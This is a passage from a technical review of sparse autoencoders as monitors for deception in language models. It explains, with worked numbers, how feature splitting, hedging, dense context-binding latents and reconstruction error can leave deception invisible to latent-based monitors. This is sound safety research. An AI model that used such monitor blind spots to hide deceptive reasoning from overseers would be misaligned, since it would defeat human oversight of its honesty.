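Absorption leaves a general latent in place, but the latent fails to fire on some inputs that contain its concept. Feature splitting can remove the general latent altogether, because a larger SAE often uses several latents for a concept that a smaller SAE represents with one. Feature hedging, the opposite fault, mixes several concepts in a single latent. In both cases, the dictionary may have no clean "deception" latent for an analyst to find.

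### The letter L and the test for splitting

A well-known early example involves base64, a way of writing data as text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recall that one base64 latent split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Martin-Linares and Ling describe how a "punctuation marks" latent may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general.

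*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) gives a formal definition. Treat each latent as the set of inputs on which it fires, and let θ be the broad latent and θ₁, …, θᵣ the narrow ones. Then splitting means

θ ≈ θ₁ ∪ … ∪ θᵣ, with θⱼ ∩ θₗ ≈ ∅ for j ≠ l

The narrow latents together cover what the broad one covered, with almost no overlap, so a monitor loses no coverage as long as it reads all of them.

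Chanin and colleagues measured splitting in their first-letter tests. In a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, for layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, two latents matched the probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase l, and latent 7657 fires on those that start with a capital L.

To detect such cases, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero. They kept the k latents with the largest weights and trained an ordinary linear probe on only those, for every k from 1 to 15. As in their absorption test, they counted a split if adding one latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. The score for L jumped when k went from 1 to 2, while the score for N hardly changed. Splits like the one for L produced jumps of 0.05 to 0.1. Sparser SAEs split letters more often. The researchers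 do not think a split like L's is necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to identify and some users may prefer two.

This test works well for a concept split across two or three latents, but less well for one split across many. If a concept splits evenly over n latents that never fire by mistake, k of them have a recall of k/n and an F1 score of 2k/(n + k). With 20 latents, the test reaches its limit of 15, which cover 75% of cases. With 50, it stops after 8, which cover only 16% of cases. With 100, the second latent adds only 0.02 to the F1 score, so the test reports no split, and the only warning would be the first latent's low F1 score of 0.02.

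### Watching three latents out of twenty

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 answers are deceptive, and that deception splits evenly over 20 latents. Each latent fires on five different deceptive answers and on 0.1% of the harmless ones. An analyst who finds three of these latents and flags any answer that activates at least one will catch 15 of the 100 deceptive answers, a recall of 15%.

Watching all 20 latents catches every lie, but it can also raise the false positive rate. The rate stays at 0.1% if the latents all misfire on the same harmless answers, but rises to 2% if each misfires on different ones. In that worst case, the operator gets about 2,000 false alarms and 100 correct ones, compared with about 300 false alarms and 15 correct ones from the three-latent monitor. Each flag is just as likely to be correct, but there are many more to review. To keep the overall rate at 0.1%, the operator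 would have to raise the thresholds until each latent misfired on only about 0.005% of harmless answers, and would then miss the lies on which the latents fire weakly.

Researchers can test this approach on chess, where they know exactly what is on the board. Shi and colleagues review a study of SAEs for a model trained on records of chess games. When a single latent had to identify each property of the board, the best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1. The researchers then predicted a property whenever any latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for that property fired, which gave a score of 0.85. Linear probes scored 0.98 on both tests. The two tests measure slightly different things, but the results suggest that many properties had no good latent of their own and could still be recovered from several latents together. However, the researchers needed labels for every property to choose those latents.

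A concept can also spread over several latents that fire at the same time. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) suggests this as a reason individual latents in a larger dictionary may get low scores, since each carries only a fraction of the concept's signal. For example, if four latents equally share a deception signal of 4, each has an activation of 1, so a threshold of 2 on each latent flags nothing. A latent classifier that adds the four activations would recover the full signal.

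### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

An SAE with too few latents has to leave some concepts without one. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that it mixes these concepts into the latents it has, instead of ignoring them as it ideally would. They trained an SAE with a single latent on synthetic activations containing two perpendicular concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the latent learned only the more common one. When the second concept occurred only alongside the first, the latent's direction also included about a quarter as much of the second as of the first. When the second concept was less likely to occur when the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of the second.

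Hedging comes from the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. In one of their settings, concept p occurs alone in 30% of activations and together with concept c in 10%. Suppose the latent uses the same direction to encode and decode, and let θ be the angle by which that direction tilts from p towards c. The average squared error is then

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ)

A pure p latent, with θ = 0, has an error of 0.10. Tilting it by 17° lowers the error to 0.07, because the tilted latent reconstructs p alone slightly worse but p and c together much better. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because c never occurs without p, so the tilted latent fires no more often than the pure one.

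To look for hedging in a real model, the researchers took SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each, and continued training. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should shift as the new latents take over the concepts mixed into them. The shift was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it still exceeded the level expected from noise at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which learned to fire on CSS, the code that sets a web page's style. The new latent's direction was removed most from an old latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to CSS files.

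Absorption gets worse as a dictionary grows and hedging gets worse as it shrinks, so no size avoids both. The Matryoshka design reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its smallest dictionaries are narrow SAEs. The two faults push a parent latent's encoder in opposite directions, so they can be balanced against each other. Giving each inner dictionary's loss 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one's improved several scores over both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE.

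The benefit of a wider dictionary also depends on the model. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi (2026), in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs*, taught models facts about fictional authors and then suppressed the latents most specific to one author. They divided the damage to the model's predictions about that author by the damage to its predictions about others. Widening the dictionary from about 4,000 latents to 64,000 raised this ratio from 3.1 to 6.1 in Llama 3.2 1B, but lowered it from 2.3 to 2.0 in GPT-2 Small. They suppressed between 50 and 500 latents at a time, so even the higher ratios don't show that any author had a latent of their own.

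### When too few latents can fire

An SAE can have enough latents and still mix concepts if its L0 is too low. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made synthetic activations from 50 concepts, with an average of 11 present in each activation. With an L0 of 11, an SAE learned every concept exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed its own concept with others, adding those that tended to occur with it or subtracting those that tended not to. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed concepts, but many were still correct.

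At an L0 of 5, a correct dictionary has to leave about six of the 11 concepts out of each reconstruction. A mixed latent can reduce the resulting error, because if one concept makes another likely, including a little of the second lowers the error on average. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had 4.88 at the same L0. When L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is provably not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even when it starts there. Raising L0 to the right value later in training did not fully repair the latents.

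Researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0. In this experiment, that comparison would have led them to reject the correct dictionary, so a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a "deception" latent measures only deception.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that decoder directions began to overlap sharply when L0 fell below about 200. K-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks also performed best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. But in the first-letter tests, which judged one latent per letter, Chanin and colleagues got the best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 100. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed, so there may be no single right value even within one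 SAE.

### Whether a dictionary has natural units

These choices would matter less if a model had a definite list of basic concepts and every good SAE found it. Leask and colleagues call such a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete, and if its units cannot be broken down further.

To test whether SAEs are complete, researchers moved latents from larger SAEs for GPT-2 Small into smaller ones. Some of these latents reduced the smaller SAE's error, so they carried information it had lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for "make sure" that had no counterpart in an SAE with 768. Other latents increased the error because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, so the researchers had to remove the old latents when they added the new ones.

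Researchers tested whether latents can be broken down by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

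The researchers explain this with colored shapes. Given three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can learn six latents, one for each color and each shape, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE can learn nine latents, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with only one. Training for sparsity favors the nine latents, although "blue square" adds no information beyond "blue" and "square".

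Their result is evidence against treating SAE latents as basic units, but it doesn't show that meta-latents are basic either. A meta-SAE is trained under the same pressure towards sparsity, and this one explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could include something specific to Einstein that no combination of general concepts captures. The researchers say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and they recommend trying several dictionary sizes for each task.

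Dorrell's theory suggests that, in the limit, splitting continues until the dictionary has a latent for every direction in which activations occur. If an activation takes two latents to reconstruct, a new latent that points in its direction can reconstruct it with less total activation. The number of latents used can still be small if the data are simple. When the data points formed a cross, a dictionary of 30 latents used only four, one for each arm.

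A method that breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations seems to avoid endless splitting, which suggests that at least some of the splitting comes from the SAE and not the model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), this method used between 6,500 and 7,000 components no matter how many the researchers allowed. In transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate a layer's computation, the number in use grew roughly in line with the dictionary's size. The test model had only about 67 million parameters, and Shi and colleagues note that removing certain combinations of supposedly unimportant components changed its output drastically.

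SAEs can also miss directions that exist. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test in which activations came from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the known directions closely matched a latent. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. The absence of a "deception" latent is therefore weak evidence that the model has no deception direction.

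### Deception in many forms and on many topics

None of these experiments measured splitting or hedging on deception, but tests of linear probes suggest that different forms of deception have less in common than one might hope. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, covering 16 kinds of deception from white lies to forgery. Across ten datasets, a probe trained with generic instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though this overstates performance because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the results. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the model's activations did contain the information needed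 to detect deception in those datasets.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found an even larger gap with Mistral Small 3.1. One of their probes had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model followed instructions to convince a user of something false about itself. The same probe scored 0.13 on false denials of hazardous knowledge, which means it usually rated the lies as more honest than the honest answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) points to a possible reason. Nearly all the lies in the hazardous-knowledge dataset deny knowing something, whereas published "deceptive persona" prompts produce lies that control what the model discloses.

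If these forms have little in common inside the model, an SAE may never learn a general latent for them. It may also combine the forms with topics, as it does colors with shapes. Keeping five kinds of lie and ten topics separate takes 15 latents, two of which are active for each lie, while learning every combination takes 50 latents but only one is active for each lie. A latent for misleading claims about company profits might then get the label "financial reporting", and a search for labels that mention deception would miss it.

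Hedging would affect a "deception" latent differently. Imagine that lies in the SAE's training text are often about politics and seldom about finance. The latent might then measure deception plus 0.3 times politics minus 0.3 times finance. With a threshold of 1.3, it would give these results:

| Answer | Deception | Politics | Finance | Activation | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie on a neutral topic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | Yes |
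| Lie about finance | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.1 | No |
| Honest political commentary | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |

No threshold can fix this, because the honest political answer scores higher than the lie about finance. A latent classifier could correct for it by weighting separate latents for politics and finance, if the SAE has them and the training examples include both kinds of answer.

### Why splitting is easier to foresee than absorption

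Splitting usually gives an analyst more warning than absorption does. A latent for lowercase l is clearly not a complete detector of the letter L, and an analyst can easily guess that uppercase L is missing. Similarly, an analyst who finds one latent for false test reports and another for false denials has a reason to look for other kinds of lie. With absorption, a latent labeled "starts with S" looks complete, and its label gives no sign that "short" is an exception.

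This only works if the analyst can list the pieces. That is easy for letters, which come in two cases, but there is no agreed list of the forms deception can take, and a search with labeled examples finds latents only for the forms in those examples. The latents' own labels may not help either, if they name the topic of a lie instead of the lying.

Splitting and absorption also overlap. Dorrell describes absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the pieces is "none of the others". A latent that covers only the lies left over by more specific latents could look, from its top examples, like a latent for deception in general. To tell the difference, an analyst would have to check whether the latent fires on examples of each specific kind of lie.

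## Dense latents and the information analysts may discard

Absorbed and split latents fire too rarely to cover their concept, whereas dense latents fire so often that they look too unspecific to mean anything. A dense latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, and sometimes on nearly half. The texts on which it fires most strongly may have little in common, which makes it hard to label. Many researchers have therefore suspected that dense latents are noise from SAE training, and some train SAEs in a way that prevents them. If a dense latent carried a safety-relevant concept and analysts discarded it, a monitor built from the remaining latents could miss that concept.

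Analysts can also discard dense latents without meaning to. When Templeton and colleagues searched for a concept's latents, they dropped those that also fired on contrasting prompts. A latent that fires on 30% of tokens at random has a 99.9% chance of firing at least once in a 20-token prompt, so this filter would almost always drop it, even if it fired twice as strongly on deceptive prompts as on honest ones.

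*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these latents. Its figures imply that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents, at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, has roughly 105 dense ones. That is less than 1% of the dictionary, but each fires on at least one token in ten, so an average token activates more than ten of them.

### Removing the dense directions and retraining

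Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents come from the SAE or from the model. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, identified the directions that its dense latents span, removed them from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents.

The SAE trained without the dense directions learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE learned many. This happened with both dictionary sizes tested, 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents leveled off early in training, so longer training didn't remove them.

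The result suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model's activations, because the new SAE should have produced a fresh set if they were only a by-product of training. It doesn't show that each dense latent stands for a meaningful concept, and the researchers suspect that some are noisy mixtures of several sparse concepts.

### Why dense latents come in opposed pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measured this with an antipodality score. With uᵢ as a latent's encoder direction and dᵢ as its decoder direction, the score is

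sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(uᵢ, uⱼ) · cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

If two latents have cosine similarities of −0.97 for both directions, the product is 0.94. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found no duplicates. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those that fired on more than 30% of tokens. The pattern held in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and in GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B.

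An SAE needs two latents for such a direction because a latent's activation can't be negative. Dorrell worked out when this happens for an idealised dictionary with an L1 penalty and data that vary along a single line. When the penalty is small, a variable gets one latent if it is active less than half the time and an opposed pair if it is active more often.

The reason is that the dictionary's bias, the point from which it measures, is adjustable. Suppose a variable takes the values 1 to 9 equally often. If the bias is 1, a single latent can represent everything above it, with an average activation of 4. If the bias is 5, the dictionary needs one latent for higher values and another for lower ones, but their combined activation averages only 2.2. Setting the bias to the median always gives the lowest average activation. If a variable is at its minimum most of the time, the median is that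 minimum, so no second latent is needed.

This also explains why neither latent in a pair fires more than about half the time. Dorrell found that even a cluster of extreme values doesn't get a latent of its own in this setting.

If the pair tracked how guarded the model is being, a monitor that saw an inactive "guarded" latent could conclude only that the model was no more guarded than it usually was on the SAE's training text. To recover the whole scale, an analyst would have to subtract one latent's activation from the other's.

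### What dense latents track

Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort dense latents in Gemma Scope SAEs into six classes:

| Class | What it tracks | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or whole text | Sentences and paragraphs mostly before layer 10, whole texts throughout |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion, which differs from text to text | Middle layers |
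| Nullspace | Parts of the activation that barely affect which token comes next, some of which adjust the model's confidence | Last few layers |
| Alphabet | Whether the next token should start with a given letter | Final layer |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words like "the" | Early layers |
| PCA | The direction along which activations vary most | Many layers |

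The evidence is stronger for some classes than for others. Removing one nullspace latent's direction from the activations caused a large change in the model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about the next token. Freezing the model's normalisation step eliminated much of this effect, so the model seems to adjust its confidence through that step. Other nullspace latents had hardly any effect. The evidence for meaningful-word latents is only correlational. A token's part of speech predicts whether the latent fires, with an AUROC of about 0.8.

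A model might use a dense representation for position in a sentence because position matters on every token, for instance in deciding when to write a full stop. But the researchers studied only one dictionary size and sparsity level per layer, and the six classes cover less than half of the dense latents they found.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

Context-binding latents matter most for a monitor that relies on labels. They fire on long stretches of text, and the active latent in an opposed pair often changes when the topic changes. Latents 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 seemed to follow facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, but healthcare and a press conference in another.

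Sun and colleagues tested whether these latents affect what the model writes:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired.
2. They let the model continue the text normally, and then again while steering it towards each latent in turn. To steer, they removed the pair's directions and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength.
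3. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to one latent's phrases or the other's, or whether the answer was unclear.

They then counted the cases in which steering flipped the verdict. If steering had no effect, about half of these flips should go the right way by chance. For one pair at layer 13, 81.5% did.

The researchers repeated the judging with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For the eleven pairs they list, the share of unclear verdicts rose from 2–5% to 53–80%. Steering towards a latent therefore brought back what it had represented in the original text, rather than a meaning it had in every text.

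A fixed label can't describe a latent like 7541. When a language model labeled it from phrases in a single text, the labels were specific but wrong for other texts, such as childhood trauma and mental health, or mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet. When the phrases came from different texts, the labels were too vague to be useful to a monitor, such as references to specific named entities.

One can think of the pair as a slot that holds whichever idea is current. Suppose latent 7541 stood for the true accounts and latent 2009 for the version prepared for an auditor in one conversation, and the roles were reversed in the next. A label on either latent would be right in only one of the two conversations. A linear probe trained on both would have the same problem, because deception would push the activation in one direction in the first conversation and in the opposite direction in the second.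 Unlike absorption, this would also hide the concept from a monitor that reads raw activations along that direction.

The steering results favour the slot interpretation, but Sun and colleagues don't claim to have proved that such slots exist. Each latent might instead have one abstract meaning that is hard to put into words, and labels written from a single text tend to be too specific for any latent.

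### When a dominant direction can be left out

A direction can be large and important to the model but give a monitor little information. Language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the residual stream on certain tokens, often the first. The model uses them to control attention. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, massive activations concentrated between 70% and 99.9% of the activations' variance in a single direction.

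TopK SAEs reconstruct this direction in an arbitrary way. Suppose the activation is (1000, 0). One latent along (1, 0) can reconstruct it, but so can two latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 625, because their vertical parts cancel. TopK doesn't penalise the larger total activation. If a researcher switches off one of the two, the reconstruction is wrong by 375 in the vertical direction, so that latent seems very important.

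In five of the models, about 44 to 48 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents picked at random. An auditor who inspects a model's most important latents first could therefore spend most of the time on artifacts of the SAE's random start. These latents are not always dense. In Llama 3.1 8B, they fire almost exclusively on the token that marks the start of a text.

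Massive activations also inflate reconstruction scores. An SAE for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

Removing the direction before training the SAE, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, made the most important latents far more consistent between runs. But it hardly changed how well latents worked for classification. When Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 latents to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for every model, although accuracy on individual tasks changed by up to about three points.

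Linear probes on raw activations were also as accurate without the dominant direction as with it. They were right 79% to 86% of the time on the full activation, depending on the model, but only about 39% of the time on the dominant direction alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, deleting the direction raised the model's prediction loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but replacing it with its average for the same position brought the loss back to 2.60. The model depends on the direction having about its usual value, which carries little information about the particular text.

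These tasks show that leaving out a dominant direction can be harmless, though none of them involved deception. The researchers also chose what to leave out by direction rather than by how often a latent fires. In an existing SAE's ranking, excluding every latent that overlapped noticeably with the dominant direction removed only 0.7% to 3.9% of the latents in use.

### The dispute over penalising frequent latents

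Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to prevent dense latents altogether, as part of a wider study of whether SAEs are useful in practice. They started from the observation that an ordinary L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents. One latent that fires on half of all tokens costs as much as 50 latents that each fire on 1%. They replaced it with

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (1 + ωᵢ/ω₀)

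where ωᵢ is the share of tokens on which latent i fires, and ω₀ sets the frequency at which the extra cost starts to matter. With λ = 1 and ω₀ = 0.1, the dense latent costs 0.5 × 6 = 3, while the 50 rare ones together cost 0.55.

The penalty almost eliminated dense latents in SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. Reconstruction was slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK SAEs.

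To judge the result, the researchers had a language model predict each latent's activations from its description, and scored the latent by how well the predictions matched. They argue that an average over latents should be weighted by how often each latent fires, because analysts encounter frequent latents more often. For example, if an SAE had 15,900 latents that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and 100 that each fire on 30% and score 0.1, its plain average would be 0.90 but its frequency-weighted average would be 0.38. The plain averages showed no clear benefit from the new penalty, but with frequency weighting, the new SAEs tended to score better than standard JumpReLU SAEs.

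A reader of their post objected that frequent latents might be parts of real multidimensional structure, in which case breaking them into rarer latents would make the SAE less faithful to the model while improving its scores. The researchers replied that this was quite plausible and that they offered the method as an idea to build on. They had already written in the post that the penalty might merely split an uninterpretable latent into several rarer, equally uninterpretable ones.

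This incentive is strong. Under the formula, splitting the dense latent above into five that each fire on 10% of tokens cuts the total penalty from 3 to 1, even if the five together carry exactly the same information. The interpretability score can't show whether a latent is useful either, because it is calculated as if one description fit the latent in every context. A context-binding latent would score badly however useful it was to the model, and removing it would raise the average score.

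A better test for monitoring would measure whether the penalty makes harmful intent harder to detect. Smith and colleagues had such a task for the same layer of the same model but had not tried the penalised SAEs on it.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and similar tools for all the Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every tool in the collection was trained with a frequency penalty that prevented high-frequency latents. A monitor built on these SAEs therefore has no dense latents to read. Any information those latents would have carried must be spread over rarer ones or left in the reconstruction error.

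The collection also uses a version of Matryoshka training, which may counteract the frequency penalty. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* notes that absorption breaks up frequent, general concepts such as parts of speech in standard SAEs, and expects Matryoshka SAEs to find them more easily. A frequency penalty discourages latents for these concepts because they activate often.

### Could a deceptive role be dense?

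A model that plays a deceptive role has to stay consistent for a whole conversation. It might represent the role the way it represents its position in a text, along a direction that is present on every token. An SAE might then represent the role with dense latents, and an analyst who discarded them would lose the signal. This is a hypothesis. None of the six classes of dense latents that Sun and colleagues identified is a safety concept, and neither they nor Delisle and Tan tested for one.

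A deceptive role might not produce a dense latent. A language model can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to represent the role on every token. Density is also measured across the whole dataset, not within one conversation. If a deceptive role is present on every token of 1% of conversations, its latent fires on about 1% of tokens, which is too few for a frequency filter to remove it.

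The hypothesis is more plausible if the model uses a scale that applies to all text, such as how candid the speaker is, or a slot that holds whatever the current role is. A filter could also remove a good latent if an analyst measured its frequency on the wrong data. For example, in a test set where half the conversations are deceptive, an ideal "deception" latent would fire on half the tokens.

Even if a dense latent did track deception, monitors would need to interpret it carefully. Suppose it fires on 30% of tokens in honest conversations and 40% in deceptive ones. A single token provides almost no evidence of deception. Over 1,000 independent tokens, the expected counts are 300 and 400, a difference of about seven standard deviations. But if the latent switches on and off in blocks of 50 tokens, as a context-binding latent might, those 1,000 tokens provide only 20 independent observations,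 and the difference shrinks to about one standard deviation.

To support the hypothesis, researchers would need conversations on many topics, some with a hidden deceptive role and some without. A dense latent, or a pair of them, should separate the two groups on topics not used to select it, and suppressing it should make the model stop playing the role. The conversations would have to be equally long, because otherwise a latent that only tracks position in the text could separate them.

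If researchers removed all the dense directions and a newly trained probe still detected the role just as well, that would be the clearest evidence that discarding them does not create a blind spot. Delisle and Tan got the equivalent result for sentiment and news topics when they removed the dominant direction. The dense directions might still hold a second copy of the role, but a monitor would not need it.

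## Reconstruction error and what the dictionary leaves out

A concept can also be missing from the latents and remain only in the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂. The language model computes with the whole activation, so it can still use the concept.

### Same latents, different errors

If two answers produce identical latent activations but different reconstruction errors, a monitor that reads only latents must give both the same score, whether it tracks one latent or feeds all of them into a neural network. If one answer is honest and the other deceptive, the monitor has to flag both or neither.

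A concept left in the reconstruction error can still affect the latents, because the encoder takes the whole activation as input, including directions that the decoder doesn't reconstruct. The missing concept can therefore raise or lower the latent for another concept. Deception may also tend to occur with concepts that do have latents, such as secrecy, but a classifier that relied on those latents would miss lies that don't involve these concepts and flag honest answers that do.

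A probe on the SAE's reconstruction also misses the error, because it applies its weights w to the reconstruction x̂ but not to the error e. Smith and colleagues trained a probe of this kind to detect harmful intent.

### How little variance a concept needs

Researchers usually report the size of the error as the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

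where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means that the SAE does no better than always guessing the average. Values above 1, as *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) points out, mean that it does worse than that. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU.

An SAE can have a low FVU and still lose a whole concept. Suppose activations have a total variance of 1,000, and an SAE has an FVU of 20%, so its average squared error is 200. Suppose also that deception shifts the activation by 10 along one direction, on 1% of tokens. If the SAE drops this shift entirely, the average squared error rises by 10² × 0.01 = 1, and the FVU rises from 20% to 20.1%. If deception occurs on only one token in 10,000, the FVU rises by 0.001 percentage points.

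A linear probe could still detect this concept almost perfectly. If other text varies along the direction with a standard deviation of 1, a probe with a threshold of 5 would catch nearly every deceptive token and almost never flag other text. The FVU measures how much a direction varies across all text, but monitoring depends on how well the direction separates deceptive from honest text.

A low FVU doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own concepts either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These SAEs explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for normally trained ones, and their latents were nearly as easy for a language model to describe.

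An SAE that explains less variance can even be more useful. *ReSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, after removing a linearly predictable part of them. These SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but better preserved the model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once.

An operator could treat a large reconstruction error on an answer as a warning. *Beyond Interpretability* did something similar with image models, using SAE latents to steer the model but falling back on the unsteered model when the FVU was high. In the example above, the squared error on a deceptive token would be about 300 instead of the usual 200. However, harmless text of a kind that was rare in the SAE's training data would also produce large errors, so a large error would show only that the latents are unreliable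 on that answer, not that the answer is deceptive.

### What the error consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They collected about 247,000 activations from general text, fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of them and tested the regressions on the rest.

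They first predicted the squared length of the error from the original activation. The regression explained 70% to 95% of the variance, although it worked less well in the first and last few layers. Errors would be predictable in this way if they consisted largely of concepts that the SAE had not learned. Suppose an SAE misses two concepts with perpendicular directions m₁ and m₂, which have strengths of 2 and 3 whenever they occur. The squared error is 4 when only the first is present, 9 when only the second is, and 13 when both are. If nothing else in the activation lies along m₁ or m₂, the dot product of the activation with 2m₁ + 3m₂ equals the squared error in each case.

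The researchers then used regression to predict each entry of the error vector. The regression explained between 15% and 72% of the vector's variance, and less for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents. If an SAE rebuilds everything except one direction m of length 1, the error is (m·x)m, a linear function of x. But if the SAE gets its latents' strengths wrong in a way that depends on which other latents fire, the error is not a linear function of x. Predictable errors therefore suggest that SAEs err mostly by failing to learn whole sets of directions.

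Shrinkage alone does not explain the regression's predictions. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the original activations, but if the regression had predicted only this shrinkage, the predicted error would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1 rather than the observed value of around 0.5.

By comparing SAEs of different widths at a similar L0, Engels and colleagues divided the error into three parts:

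| Part of the error | How they identified it | Probable content | Effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent features | It shrinks as SAEs get wider | Concepts that have no latent yet | Shrinks further |
| Remaining linear error | A linear function of the activation predicts it, but extrapolation suggests it never disappears | Dense structure that a few latents can't represent | Levels off |
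| Nonlinear error | Neither the reconstruction nor the linear prediction accounts for it | Mostly mistakes that the SAE introduces | Stays roughly constant in middle layers |

If deception is an absent feature, a wider dictionary may eventually include a latent for it. If it is part of the dense structure, more latents won't help, but a linear probe on the raw activation might still detect it. Nonlinear error probably involves concepts that do have latents, but those latents activate too strongly or too weakly, which might mislead a monitor. A wider dictionary would not fix this.

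The split depends on a levelling off that the researchers inferred by extending a fitted curve beyond the largest SAEs, and the contents in the table are their hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, they treated one SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations, added known amounts of noise, and estimated the parts again. The estimate of dense structure correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to these stand-in activations, and the estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the new reconstructions.

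They also trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear errors of one Gemma 2 9B SAE. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the one trained on the nonlinear error, whose latents were also about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the linear error contains more concepts that an SAE could still learn. The nonlinear error still matters, because adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

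A better encoder hardly reduced the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues kept an SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with a search for a better combination of latents for each activation, which lowered total FVU by 3–5%.

Wider SAEs also tend to fail on the same tokens as narrower ones. The researchers could predict a wider SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a narrow SAE's squared error on that token by a single constant. The prediction became less accurate as the difference in width grew, but remained good overall. An operator who switched to a wider dictionary would therefore get somewhat smaller errors, but the largest ones would mostly fall on the same tokens. If a certain kind of lie produced large errors in the old SAE, it would probably do so in the new one.

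### Evidence that the model uses the error

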